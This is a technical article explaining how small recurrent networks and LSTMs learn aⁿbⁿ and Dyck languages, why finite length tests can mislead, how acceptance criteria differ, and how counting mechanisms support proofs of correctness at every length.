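# Proving that a small recurrent network accepts aⁿbⁿ and similar languages at every length

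## Formal languages, recurrent networks and what a test set leaves open

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a short list of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. Since about 1990 researchers have trained such networks on artificial languages with exact rules, because anyone can work out the right answer for every string, which isn't possible in English. A standard example is aⁿbⁿ, which consists of strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Many networks learn to handle strings of the lengths used in training and somewhat longer ones. For a few small networks there is also a mathematical argument that they handle strings of every length.

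### Strings, grammars and memory

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, such as {a, b}. A string is a finite sequence of those symbols, and a formal language is a set of strings over a fixed alphabet that an exact rule picks out. The set can be infinite. The language aⁿbⁿ, with n at least 1, contains ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on without end, and excludes aab, abb and ba. A grammar generates a language by rewriting, and for aⁿbⁿ two rules are enough:

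- S → aSb
- S → ab

To get aaabbb, start from S, apply the first rule twice and finish with the second: S, aSb, aaSbb, aaabbb.

*Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) uses a probabilistic version of a nearly identical grammar in its experiments. The grammar applies S → aSb with probability 0.7 and otherwise deletes S, so it also generates the empty string. A sampled string has n ≥ k with probability 0.7ᵏ, so fewer than one in a thousand reaches n = 20. The longest string in the training set had n = 21.

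Computer scientists classify languages by the memory needed to recognise them. A language is regular if it can be recognised by a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory. "Any number of a's, then any number of b's" is regular, since the machine only has to record whether it has read a b yet. A language is context-free if it can be generated by a grammar like the one above, with a single symbol on the left of each rule. A finite automaton with a stack, a list where symbols are added and removed only at the top, is enough to recognise any context-free language. The language aⁿbⁿ is context-free. It is not regular, because the machine must have a record of how many a's it read when it reaches the first b, and a machine with 50 states cannot distinguish 51 different counts.

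Recognizing aⁿbⁿ takes unbounded memory, but a single counter is enough. The machine adds 1 for each a, subtracts 1 for each b, and accepts if the count ends at 0 and no a comes after a b. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, describe this machine with three states and one counter. The same counter works for Dyck-1, the language of well-matched brackets of one kind, where the count must end at 0 and never drop below it.

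Dyck-2, which has two kinds of bracket, is harder. The beginnings ([ and [( contain the same brackets, so a counter for each kind would hold the same values after either one. But if the next symbol is a closing bracket, it must be ] after ([ and ) after [(. The machine therefore has to store the order of the brackets, which requires a stack. What counters can recognise also does not follow the usual ranking of languages. Two counters are enough for aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which is not context-free, but Weiss and colleagues point out that counter machines reading one symbol per step cannot recognise the context-free language of palindromes.

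### The networks

The simple recurrent network, or Elman network, has one update equation:

$$h_t = \phi(Wx_t + Uh_{t-1} + b)$$

Here $x_t$ is a vector representing the current symbol, usually with a 1 in that symbol's place and 0 elsewhere, and $h_{t-1}$ is the state from the previous step. The state usually starts at all zeros. Training sets the weight matrices $W$ and $U$ and the bias vector $b$, and the network uses the same values at every step, however long the string. The activation function $\phi$ acts on each entry of its input vector separately, and its shape largely determines whether a unit can hold a large count.

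| Activation | Formula | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $\max(0, z)$ | Leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0 |
| Sigmoid | $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ | Squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1 |
| tanh | $(e^z - e^{-z})/(e^z + e^{-z})$ | Squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1 |
| Unit step | 1 for $z > 0$, 0 for $z < 0$ | An on-off switch; its value at exactly 0 is a convention |

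Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced the Long Short-Term Memory network, or LSTM, in 1997. It keeps a memory vector $c_t$ in addition to the state $h_t$. Sigmoid units called gates control what enters the memory, what stays and what comes out. In the equations, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

| Equation | Reading |
|---|---|
| $f_t = \sigma(W^f x_t + U^f h_{t-1} + b^f)$ | Forget gate: the share of each old memory value to keep |
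| $i_t = \sigma(W^i x_t + U^i h_{t-1} + b^i)$ | Input gate: the share of the new proposal to let in |
| $o_t = \sigma(W^o x_t + U^o h_{t-1} + b^o)$ | Output gate: the share of the memory to show |
| $\tilde{c}_t = \tanh(W^c x_t + U^c h_{t-1} + b^c)$ | The proposal: what this symbol would add to the memory |
| $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$ | New memory: what the network keeps plus what it lets in |
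| $h_t = o_t \odot g(c_t)$ | New state: the visible part of the memory, with $g$ either tanh or no change at all |

If the forget and input gates equal 1 and the proposal is +1 for an a and −1 for a b, then one entry of $c_t$ is exactly the counter described above. But in real-number arithmetic the sigmoid never reaches 1 and tanh never reaches ±1, so a trained LSTM can only come very close to those settings.

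### Predicting the next symbol

In most of these experiments the network predicts the next symbol at every step, rather than giving a yes or no at the end of a string. The symbol # opens each string, and the network must predict it again when the string is complete. An output layer turns the state into a probability for each of a, b and #, typically with a softmax, which exponentiates the raw scores and rescales the results to add up to 1. The task runs as follows on #aabb#.

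| Step | Symbol read | Legal next symbols | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | # | a | With n at least 1, every string begins with an a |
| 2 | a | a or b | One a so far, and n is still open |
| 3 | a | a or b | Two a's so far, and n is still open |
| 4 | b | b | Two a's against one b |
| 5 | b | # | The counts match |

During the a's, the next symbol can't be predicted with certainty, so the best a network can do is give the true probabilities, which under the probabilistic grammar above are 0.7 for another a and 0.3 for a b. After the first b, the rest of the string must be n − 1 more b's and then #. Suzgun, Belinkov and Shieber (2018), in *On Evaluating the Generalization of LSTM Models in Formal Languages*, set the same task with a different end marker and train the network to output every legal next symbol instead of probabilities.

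Nearly all of the difficulty is in step 5, where the network has to switch from b to # at the right moment. An ordinary accuracy score can hide a failure there. When n = 1,000, a network that predicts b at every step after the first b gets 999 of the 1,000 predictable symbols right without counting.

### What the length tests found

Any test set has a longest string, so a network can be right on the whole set and wrong at the next length up. This has happened repeatedly over the past 25 years.

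Felix Gers and Jürgen Schmidhuber set the early standard. Their conference paper, *Long Short-Term Memory Learns Context Free and Context Sensitive Languages*, presented LSTMs as, to their knowledge, the first recurrent networks to learn aⁿbⁿcⁿ. A survey table in *Benchmarking Neural Network Generalization for Grammar Induction* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2023) lists the results from their 2001 journal article. An LSTM trained on aⁿbⁿ with n up to 30 was right up to n = 1,000, and one trained on aⁿbⁿcⁿ with n up to 40 was right up to n = 500. The aⁿbⁿcⁿ test stopped at n = 500, according to *Learning Context Sensitive Languages with LSTM Trained with Kalman Filters*, a 2002 follow-up by Gers, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues.

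The follow-up also shows that networks that had all learned their training strings differed widely in how far they generalized. With n up to 10 in training, ordinary gradient descent produced LSTMs that were correct up to n = 28 on average and n = 52 at best. One network trained instead with the Kalman filter, a method that uses the whole history of past errors, was correct up to n = 10,000, again the largest n tested. At another setting of the same method, the average was 434 and the best 2,743.

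A 2018 experiment by Weiss and colleagues is a clear example of a network that scores perfectly on a test set but fails on longer strings. They trained an LSTM with ten memory entries to recognise aⁿbⁿ, using correct and incorrect strings with n up to 100. It scored 100% on 1,000 test strings, which were made by drawing n from 0 to 200 and then shifting each letter's count by up to 2. Beyond n = 256, it began to reject aⁿbⁿ and to accept strings with one b too many.

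They traced the failure to gates that stop short of 1. In their example, a counter goes up by 0.99 for each a and down by only 0.98 for each b, which leaves 0.01n after n of each. At n = 98 the leftover is 0.98, the amount subtracted for one b, so the network predicts another b. This build-up of error with length is called drift. Gers and colleagues had described something similar in their own networks, which counted up in slightly smaller steps than they counted down. Unless some other part of the network corrects it, a mismatch too small to cause an error at n = 500 will cause one at some larger n.

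Some researchers have drawn stronger conclusions than their tests supported. In *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019), Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues trained LSTMs on Dyck-1 strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 52 to 100. Nine of ten runs were perfect and the tenth made one mistake, and they concluded from this that LSTMs can do unbounded counting. According to the 2023 survey by Lan and colleagues, El-Naggar and colleagues tested longer strings in 2022 and found wrong predictions at lengths under 1,000. A network that succeeds at one length can also fail at shorter ones. In their 2018 experiments, Suzgun and colleagues saw LSTMs miss some short strings and then get many long ones right.

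The 2023 paper also set out to make such results comparable, with a benchmark that rewards learning a lot from little data. A network scores b if it trains on 1,000/b strings and then passes on the next 1,000 × b strings, taken in order of length. For aⁿbⁿ, a score of 10 meant training on 100 strings, the longest with n = 20, and passing at every n from 21 to 10,020. When networks could pass with up to 0.5% of the predictable symbols wrong, all four kinds tested scored 10. When Lan and colleagues allowed no errors, the LSTM and an LSTM with an added stack fell below 1, and a network with a more flexible external memory fell to 1. The LSTM had scored high earlier because it predicted the long runs of easy b's correctly, even though it got the final # wrong.

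Only small networks found by a genetic search kept a score of 10. The search minimises the combined length of a description of the network and a description of the data. The network it found for aⁿbⁿ had a single hidden unit. Lan and colleagues ran it up to n = 35,000 without an error and stopped because the runs were taking too long. They did not prove that it was correct at every length, and they said that no score from finite tests can single out a network that is right on every string. The same search failed on aⁿbⁿcⁿ in this benchmark, even at the lenient pass mark.

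Newer tests show the same pattern. In 2024 Lan and colleagues trained LSTMs on strings with n up to 21 and used n = 22 to 71 for validation, the held-out check during development. Their best trained network made its first mistake at n = 73. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, also show this pattern, and *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) would be one example.

The languages there are harder than aⁿbⁿ because the number of c's depends on a product of powers of the other two counts. Accuracy was very high on strings of up to 500 symbols, the range used in training, and generally lower on strings of 501 to 1,000.

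*Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (April 2026) still used the old method, training on bracket strings of at most 40 symbols and testing at lengths up to 2,560. Its language has 30 kinds of bracket, nested at most five deep, so the stack has about 25 million possible contents. Because that number is finite, a network could be correct at every length without unbounded memory.

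A finite test can also make a network look better than it is. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, tested networks on all strings up to a cut-off length, weighted by their true probabilities. On a language of nested sums, one network scored 0.4% better than the theoretical optimum. This is not evidence of a better solution, because no model can beat the true probabilities over the whole language.

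### Expressing a solution, finding one, and proving that a network is one

An architecture can express a solution to aⁿbⁿ if some setting of its weights is right for every n. Weiss and colleagues argued that the LSTM can do this by giving a general recipe for counting. In 2024, Lan and colleagues followed the recipe to build an LSTM by hand, which they call "golden". It was right on every n from 1 to 1,500, and they present its output probabilities as correct for any n. Because it was built by hand, it is not evidence about what training would produce.

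Training finds a solution only if, given a finite sample of strings, it returns weights that are right for every n. Lan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they knew of no network trained by gradient descent that had been shown to work on strings orders of magnitude longer than its training strings. The Kalman-filter run that went from n = 10 to n = 10,000 is close to a counterexample, but it did not use plain gradient descent and was also tested only up to a finite length. Abudy and colleagues started gradient descent at networks that were already perfect, to make the task as easy as possible. With the usual training objectives, the weights still moved away and the test scores got worse.

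The remaining claim is that a particular trained network's weights are right for every n. More testing can refute this claim, but proving it requires an argument from the weights themselves, with a formula for the network's state after any number of a's and b's. Lan, Geyer, Chemla and Katzir gave arguments of this kind in 2022 for networks evolved from 500 training strings, with n no higher than 22 for aⁿbⁿ. In the 2023 survey table, their entry for the longest string solved is ∞, while every other entry is a number. Such an argument covers only the network whose weights it uses, so a second run of the same search could still produce a network that fails.

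## What it means for a network to accept a language

A finite automaton accepts a string if it finishes in a state marked as accepting. A network finishes with a list of numbers, and Lan and colleagues noted in their 2023 benchmark that there is no standard rule for turning those numbers into "accepted" or "rejected". Researchers have to choose such a rule, called an acceptance criterion, before the claim that a network accepts exactly aⁿbⁿ means anything. The same network can pass under one criterion and fail under another.

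### Five criteria

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Yes/no output | After the last symbol, one output value gives the verdict, for example "accepted" if it is at least 1/2 |
| Deterministic accuracy | Wherever only one next symbol is legal, the network gives that symbol the highest probability |
| Per-step threshold | The network accepts a string if it gave each symbol in it, including the final #, a probability of at least ε |
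| Exact zeros | The network gives every illegal next symbol a probability of exactly 0, and every legal one more than 0 |
| Whole distribution | At every step, the network's probabilities equal those of the grammar that generates the strings |

Suppose a network counts perfectly but always gives each illegal next symbol a probability of 0.01 and divides the rest equally among the legal ones. After #aab, it gives b a probability of 0.98, and a and # 0.01 each. Its deterministic accuracy is 100%. With ε = 0.05 it accepts exactly aⁿbⁿ, but with ε = 0.005 it also accepts aab, because the premature # has a probability of 0.01, which exceeds ε. It fails the test of exact zeros because it gives illegal symbols 0.01 instead of 0. It also fails to match the whole distribution, because during the a's it gives a and b 0.495 each, where the grammar has 0.7 and 0.3. It has no yes/no output unless someone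 adds one and trains it.

Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020) formally define the per-step threshold in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*. By their definition, a network generates a language if, for some threshold ε above 0 that is the same at every length, the strings that pass are exactly the strings of the language. They point out that one network therefore generates several languages, depending on ε, and that a softmax network generates the set of all strings if ε is small enough, because softmax gives every symbol some probability. The softmax result holds in their setting because each unit stores a fixed number of bits, so the network has finitely many states and there is a smallest probability that it ever outputs. If a counter can grow without limit, a symbol's probability can keep shrinking as the string gets longer, and there may be no such minimum.

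Exact zeros remove the need to choose ε, but softmax can't produce them in exact arithmetic. The evolved networks can, because they use a different output rule. *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lan, Geyer and colleagues, 2021), the paper behind the 2022 proofs mentioned above, describes this rule, which replaces negative outputs with 0 and rescales the rest to add up to 1.

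The evolved network for aⁿbⁿ gives # a probability of about 3 in 10 million while b's are still missing. If any probability above 0 is enough for acceptance, this network accepts aab. With a per-step threshold of 0.01, it rejects aab and every other illegal string. The evolved network for Dyck-1 gives illegal symbols a probability of exactly 0, but the probability it gives to another opening bracket falls towards 0 as more brackets are open. With any fixed threshold ε above 0, it therefore rejects some legal strings. Calling both networks correct requires a different criterion for each.

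Matching the whole distribution is the strictest of the five. Abudy and colleagues require it of the perfect networks they use as starting points, because a network can always rank the right symbol first and still assign the wrong probabilities. It also depends on the grammar's probabilities as well as the language. Changing the probability that the grammar continues from 0.7 to 0.6 would change the correct probabilities without changing the strings in aⁿbⁿ.

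If a network's probabilities match the true ones exactly, it accepts the language, since illegal symbols have a true probability of 0. A close match doesn't guarantee this. The usual measure of closeness is cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the symbols that actually came next, which is lowest when the network's probabilities are the true ones. One network that Abudy and colleagues evolved for aⁿbⁿ, with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights, came within 0.2% of the optimum on the test set. But it gave a probability of 0 to a symbol that did come next, which makes the cross-entropy infinite. They got the 0.2% figure only after replacing zeros with 10⁻¹⁰. The network therefore rejects a string of the language under either a per-step threshold or exact zeros. The test set weights strings by their true probability, so an error on a rare string has little effect on the average.

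In the 2021 paper's Dyck-1 results, two criteria rank an Elman network and the evolved network in opposite orders. After training on 100 strings, the Elman network had a cross-entropy of 0.945 bits per symbol and the evolved network had 1.107, against an optimum of 0.882. Lan and colleagues also measured how often each network gave every illegal symbol a probability below 0.005. The Elman network did so at 10.9% of steps and the evolved network at 69.9%.

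### What a score of 99.8% can hide

In the 2021 paper, Lan and colleagues compared their evolved networks with standard ones in 84 configurations, each trained three times. None of the standard networks reached 100% deterministic accuracy on the test sets. For aⁿbⁿ, the one with the best cross-entropy scored 99.8%.

A string of aⁿbⁿ has n + 1 predictable symbols: the first a, every b except the first, and the final #. With the smaller training set, the test ran from n = 15 to n = 1,015, so n averaged 515 and a string had 516 predictable symbols on average. If a network gets one of them wrong in every string, its accuracy is

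$$1 - \frac{1}{516} \approx 99.8\%.$$

With the larger training set, n ran from 23 to 1,023 and averaged 523. One miss per string again gives 99.8%. A network that never predicts # at the right moment, and so gets no string completely right, would have the reported score.

The same calculation works for three other languages in the paper. Suppose a network predicts the first a correctly and after that always predicts a repeat of the previous letter. It will miss every predictable change of letter, as well as the final #.

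| Language | Predictable symbols | Misses per string | Accuracy from repeating | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | n + 1 | 1 | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| aⁿb²ⁿ | 2n + 1 | 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 2n + 1 | 2 | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿdⁿ | 3n + 1 | 3 | 99.8% | 99.8% |

For a fifth language, aⁿbᵐcⁿ⁺ᵐ, repeating the last letter scores about 98.8% and 99.0% on the two test sets, and the reported score is 98.9% on both.

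This is suggestive, but it shows only that the scores are compatible with the networks missing the end of every string. The smaller aⁿbⁿ test had 516,516 predictable symbols, and any number of misses from 775 to 1,291 rounds to 99.8%. A network that got 500 b's wrong in each of two long strings and nothing else wrong would also score 99.8%, with 999 of the 1,001 strings right. To tell these cases apart, one would need to know the errors in each string.

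This also applies to the evolved networks. The one trained on 500 strings of aⁿbⁿcⁿdⁿ scored 99.9%, but a network that made one error in every string would get the same score. The paper contains no proof for that language.

Another problem with deterministic accuracy is that it ignores every step where more than one symbol is legal. A network could give a, b and # a probability of 1/3 each throughout the a's and still score 100%. With a per-step threshold of 0.3, that network would accept aaa, which is not in aⁿbⁿ.

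### Why not use the probability of the whole string?

A network can't accept an infinite language if it accepts only strings whose symbol probabilities multiply to more than a fixed cutoff above zero. The probabilities of all strings add up to at most 1, so at most a million strings can have a probability of one in a million or more. By the same reasoning, any cutoff above zero lets the network accept only finitely many strings.

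For aⁿbⁿ, with a generator that continues with probability 0.7 and always produces at least one a, the string with n a's has probability

$$P(a^n b^n) = 0.3 \times 0.7^{\,n-1}.$$

A cutoff of one in a million therefore rejects every legal string from n = 37 on. Lowering the cutoff admits longer legal strings, but eventually illegal ones as well. The evolved aⁿbⁿ network assigns a probability of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ to the empty string, which is illegal here, and about 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ to a⁴³b⁴³, so any cutoff low enough to accept a⁴³b⁴³ also accepts the empty string.

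If we correct for length by taking the average probability per symbol (the geometric mean), a long string can offset one very improbable symbol with many probable ones. For the same network, the illegal string of 100 a's and 99 b's has an average of about 0.77, even though its final # has a probability of only 3 in 10 million. That is higher than the average for the legal string ab, which is about 0.67.

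Hewitt and colleagues put the threshold on single steps because the probability of a whole string has to approach zero as the string gets longer, while the probability of each legal next symbol can stay above a fixed value. In aⁿbⁿ, the true probability of a legal next symbol is at least 0.3 for every n.

### Strings outside the language

Testing a network only on legal strings can reveal strings it wrongly rejects, but not strings it wrongly accepts. For example, a network that accepts every string passes any such test.

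El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2023), in *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences*, studied a network with a single linear unit. The network accepts a string if the unit's value is exactly 0 after the last symbol. If the unit adds 1 for each opening bracket and subtracts 1 for each closing bracket, the network accepts exactly the strings with equal numbers of each. Dyck-1 also requires that the count never drop below 0. On the string )( the unit goes to −1 and back to 0, and it also ends at 0 on the string (), so no rule based only on the final value can accept () and reject )(.

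A network for Dyck-1 must therefore treat a negative count differently from a positive one, and El-Naggar and colleagues point out that a single linear unit can't do that. They also note that in 2019 Suzgun and colleagues trained and tested their networks only on valid Dyck-1 strings. A plain counter makes no errors on that data, even though it accepts the invalid string )(.

Per-step criteria catch the error in a string like )( more easily than a final yes/no output does. The string is already wrong at its first symbol, because no bracket is open, and it is rejected if the network gives the closing bracket a probability below ε at that point. With a yes/no output, the network has to store a record of the violation until the end of the string, whatever symbols follow.

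Training a network to predict every legal next symbol also gives it information about illegal strings without showing it any. *Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade, 2026) gives the example of the language of strings made only of 1s. Every string in it also belongs to the set of all strings of 0s and 1s, so no number of legal examples can distinguish the two languages. Labelling each prefix by whether it belongs to the language doesn't help, because here every prefix does. But a label that marks 0 as an illegal next symbol rules out every string that continues that way. The paper proves that such labels are enough in principle for finite automata, because if two automata accept different languages, their labels differ on some string of the target language, provided that language is nonempty.

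### Training networks on illegal strings

The other option is to show the network illegal strings directly. Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, argue for this approach because formal language theory is about machines that accept or reject strings, while most experiments measure something else. They trained simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and transformers with a yes/no output on 18 languages, and counted a string as accepted if that output was at least 1/2.

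About half of the strings were illegal. Butoi and colleagues drew half of these at random and made the rest by inserting, deleting or replacing symbols in legal strings, usually only a few. They checked that both kinds were outside the language.

The edited strings are included because random ones are often too easy to reject. The language aⁿbⁿ isn't one of the 18, but it illustrates the problem. There are about 1.1 trillion strings of 40 a's and b's, and only 41 of them have no a after a b. A network could therefore reject nearly all random strings of that length by checking the order of the letters, without counting them.

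Butoi and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 strings of at most 40 symbols and tested them on 5,010 strings of up to 500. In the more generous of two set-ups, they could also use strings of up to 80 symbols to decide when to stop training, and they reported the best of 40 networks for each architecture and language. The best simple recurrent network was perfect on six of the seven regular languages, and the best LSTM was perfect on five. Among the other 11 languages, the LSTM was perfect only on Majority, the strings with more 1s than 0s, where the simple recurrent network reached 95%. Butoi and colleagues connect the LSTM's advantage on this counting task to its ability to use memory entries as counters.

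Both kinds of recurrent network scored 92% on binary addition, where a string such as 110+01=10100 is legal if the sum is right (the digits run from lowest to highest). Among the strings with the highest loss, Butoi and colleagues found that the recurrent networks misclassified only illegal ones, which had the right format but a wrong sum. A test on legal strings alone would have missed these errors.

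In another task, the network reads a series of moves around a circle of five positions, then a digit for the final position, and must decide whether the digit is correct. In a 2023 study by Delétang and colleagues, recurrent networks were perfect on a related task that only required them to output the digit. As recognisers, recurrent networks reached 93%, and they had the most trouble with strings in the right format but with a wrong final digit. The two studies also differ in other ways, so the change of criterion may not explain the whole gap.

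A yes/no label gives the network only one bit per string, and the training signal comes only from the last step. Butoi and colleagues therefore tried adding next-symbol prediction, with or without probabilities, to the training objective. This sometimes helped. For example, the simple recurrent network needed the labels for legal next symbols to learn one of the regular languages. But no addition helped consistently, and the yes/no objective alone was best more often than any other.

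Negative examples make a test much more demanding, but it still covers only finitely many strings. The 2018 LSTM of Weiss and colleagues was trained on negative examples as well as positive ones, and it failed beyond n = 256.

### The two halves of a proof

A proof that a network accepts exactly aⁿbⁿ has to show that it accepts every string in the language and rejects every other string. Either condition alone is trivial to meet, with a network that accepts everything or one that rejects everything. Rejection looks harder to prove, because strings outside the language take far more forms, such as babba, aab, or a thousand b's.

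With a per-step threshold, a proof can rule out all illegal strings without checking each one. Every illegal string, including its final #, has a first symbol that makes it impossible to complete legally. Everything before that symbol is a legal prefix, meaning the beginning of some string in aⁿbⁿ. If the network gives that symbol a probability below ε, it rejects the string, whatever it does afterwards. In abba the symbol is the second b, and in aab it is the final #.

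So it is enough to look at legal prefixes and prove two bounds that hold at every length:

- After every legal prefix, each legal next symbol has a probability of at least ε.
- After every legal prefix, each illegal next symbol has a probability below ε.

The first bound implies acceptance and the second implies rejection. The same argument works for exact zeros, with "above 0" and "exactly 0" replacing the bounds.

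In the 2021 paper, Lan and colleagues cover rejection in one sentence, which says that the aⁿbⁿ network gives zero probability to irrelevant symbols in each phase of a legal string. This is not strictly true, since the probability of a premature # is tiny but not 0. With a per-step threshold, however, their table of values is enough to show both that the network accepts every legal string and that it rejects all others. The table gives formulas that hold for every n for the four kinds of legal prefix: the opening # alone, some a's, a's followed by fewer b's, and equal numbers of both.

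This shortcut doesn't work for a yes/no output, which depends on the state after the last symbol, so an early violation doesn't guarantee rejection. The proof must therefore cover the final state after every possible string. El-Naggar and colleagues do this for strings with equally many opening and closing brackets. They show that after any string, the unit's value is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets, times a fixed non-zero number. That value is 0 exactly when the two numbers are equal, which proves both that the network accepts every string in the language and that it rejects every other string.

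## How a recurrent network counts

Proving the two bounds for a particular network requires a formula for its state after every legal prefix. That formula depends on how the network stores the count, and small networks have stored it in three ways. A unit can add and subtract 1, an LSTM can do the same using gates, and a network of sigmoid or tanh units can encode the count as a distance that shrinks with each a and grows with each b.

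### Adding and subtracting 1

The simplest counter is a linear unit that feeds its own value back with weight 1:

$$h_t = h_{t-1} + u(x_t), \qquad u(a) = 1,\quad u(b) = -1,\quad u(\#) = 0.$$

The unit starts at 0 and takes the values 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 as it reads aaabbb. After n a's and k b's, its value is n − k, the number of a's still unmatched. The recurrent weight has to be exactly 1, because any other weight would rescale the stored count at every step.

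A ReLU unit with the same weights computes max(0, h + u) instead. The count never drops below 0 on a legal prefix, so the two units agree on every legal prefix. They differ on abb, where the linear unit ends at −1 and the ReLU unit ends at 0, the same value as after ab. This does no harm with a per-step threshold, since the network can reject the second b when it appears. But with a yes/no output at the end, a single ReLU unit can't distinguish ab from abb. Weiss and colleagues therefore use two ReLU units per counter, one counting a's and the other counting b's, and compare their difference to 0. After abb, the units hold 1 and 2.

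The output layer needs both the count and the last symbol to determine which symbols are legal next. The count is 1 after both a and aab, but another a is legal only in the first case.

### Counting behind gates

An LSTM's memory can act as the same additive counter if the forget gate f and the input gate i are both 1. Weiss and colleagues point out that the gates can also keep the count unchanged, with f = 1 and i = 0, or reset it to 0 in one step, with both at 0.

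The LSTM that Lan and colleagues built by hand in 2024 has three memory entries, and nearly all the weights in its LSTM cell are zero. The others are multiples of 127, a value they chose because it is large enough to saturate the gates and fits in seven bits.

The proposal $\tilde{c}_t$ depends only on the current symbol. It is (1, 1, 0) for #, (0, 0, 1) for a and (0, 0, −1) for b. A bias of 127 holds the forget and input gates at practically 1, so the memory is the running sum of these proposals:

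$$c_t = (1,\ 1,\ d_t), \qquad d_t = \text{number of a's} - \text{number of b's}.$$

At each step, the output gate opens the first memory entry if the current symbol is #, the second if it is a, or the third if it is b, and closes the other two. The visible state $h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$ therefore records the last symbol and, during the b's, whether any a's remain unmatched.

| Symbol read | Memory $c_t$ | Visible state $h_t$ | Prediction |
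|---|---|---|---|
| # | (1, 1, 0) | (0.76, 0, 0) | a 0.7, # 0.3 |
| a | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0.76, 0) | a 0.7, b 0.3 |
| a | (1, 1, 2) | (0, 0.76, 0) | a 0.7, b 0.3 |
| a | (1, 1, 3) | (0, 0.76, 0) | a 0.7, b 0.3 |
| b | (1, 1, 2) | (0, 0, 0.96) | b |
| b | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0.76) | b |
| b | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | # |

The first row gives # a probability of 0.3 because the grammar here also generates the empty string.

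The output layer has to produce four different distributions from three numbers. Lan and colleagues set the bias so that, on its own, it gives nearly all the probability to the end-of-string symbol #. A non-zero entry in the visible state cancels the bias and substitutes the distribution for the phase that entry represents. When the last b brings the count to 0, the visible state is all zeros, so only the bias is left and the network predicts #.

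The third entry of the visible state is tanh(d), which is 0.76 for one unmatched a and approaches 1 for many, although their description treats it as a switch. The output weights fit the value 0.76. Larger values overshoot, but this is harmless because it only raises the probability of b from about 0.9999 to at most about 0.999997.

Softmax can't produce zeros, so Lan and colleagues add 1/16,383 to each target probability before taking logarithms. An illegal symbol then gets a probability of about 6 in 100,000 at most, and every legal one gets about 0.3 or more. If the counter is exact, these bounds hold at every length, and with a per-step threshold of 0.01 the network accepts the strings aⁿbⁿ, including the empty string, and no others. The per-step threshold rejects abab at its second a, but a criterion based only on the last prediction would accept it, because the count ends at 0 and the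 network predicts #.

Lan and colleagues' claim that the network is correct for any n depends on treating the saturated gates as exactly 1, as their derivation does. The sigmoid of 127 is about 7 × 10⁻⁵⁶ less than 1. In exact arithmetic, the memory would therefore lose a little at each step, and the total loss would grow with the square of n. By n of about 3 × 10²⁷, the loss would be large enough for the network to predict # one b too early. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic rounds the gates to exactly 1, but rounding also limits how large a count can get.

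Passing the memory through tanh works for checking whether a count is 0, because tanh(0) and tanh(1) are far apart, but it works much less well for comparing two large counts, because tanh(20) and tanh(21) are almost identical. Weiss and colleagues note that an LSTM can compare counts reliably if it exposes its memory without the tanh. Dyck-1 needs only one counter, and Suzgun and colleagues reported in 2019 that an LSTM with a single hidden unit was enough in practice.

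### Counting by distance from a fixed point

Wiles and Elman (1995), in *Learning to count without a counter*, made the first close study of a trained network on this task. They trained 20 simple recurrent networks with two sigmoid hidden units on strings with n up to 11. In the network that generalized best, to n = 18 (their discussion says 21), both hidden units oscillated. The study found neither kind of counter, though Wiles and Elman had expected a unit whose value rose steadily with each a.

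To see how oscillation can store a count, consider one sigmoid unit that feeds back to itself with weight w:

$$h_t = \sigma(w h_{t-1} + \beta_x).$$

The term $\beta_x$ combines the bias with the input from the current symbol. While the network reads a run of a's, this term is constant and the unit applies the same function over and over. A fixed point is a value h* that the function leaves unchanged. Close to it, each step multiplies the distance from h* by approximately

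$$\lambda = w\,h^*(1-h^*).$$

If w is negative, the unit switches sides of h* at every step. It approaches h* if λ is between −1 and 0, and moves away if λ is below −1. Changing the input symbol changes $\beta_x$, which changes h* and λ. The same weights can therefore shrink distances during the a's and stretch them during the b's. In the network Wiles and Elman analysed, one hidden unit was active during the a's and the other during the b's.

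Now let x be the distance from the fixed point, with a sign for the side. Suppose x starts at 1, each a multiplies it by λ and each b multiplies it by μ. (In a real network the first b also moves the state from the neighbourhood of one fixed point to that of another, and this simplified version assumes that the distance survives the move.) The output layer predicts the end of the string when x exceeds 1/2. With λ = −1/2 and μ = −2, the run on aaabbb is:

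| Read | start | a | a | a | b | b | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | −1/2 | 1/4 | −1/8 | 1/4 | −1/2 | 1 |

Only the last of the three b's brings x above 1/2. In general, after n a's and k b's,

$$x = \lambda^n \mu^k, \qquad\text{and at } k = n,\quad x = (\lambda\mu)^n.$$

The output layer has one fixed cutoff for all n, so this last value has to stay on the same side of it however large n gets. If the product λμ is between 0 and 1, the value shrinks towards 0 and the network eventually misses the end of the string. With a product of 0.96, for example, x is below 1/2 from n = 17 on. If the product is above 1, the value grows, and for long enough strings x exceeds the cutoff two b's too early. A negative product would put x on the wrong side whenever n is odd. Only one value works for every n:

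$$\lambda\mu = 1.$$

Each b then exactly undoes the effect of one a. But the count is stored in ever smaller differences, so longer strings need more digits of precision.

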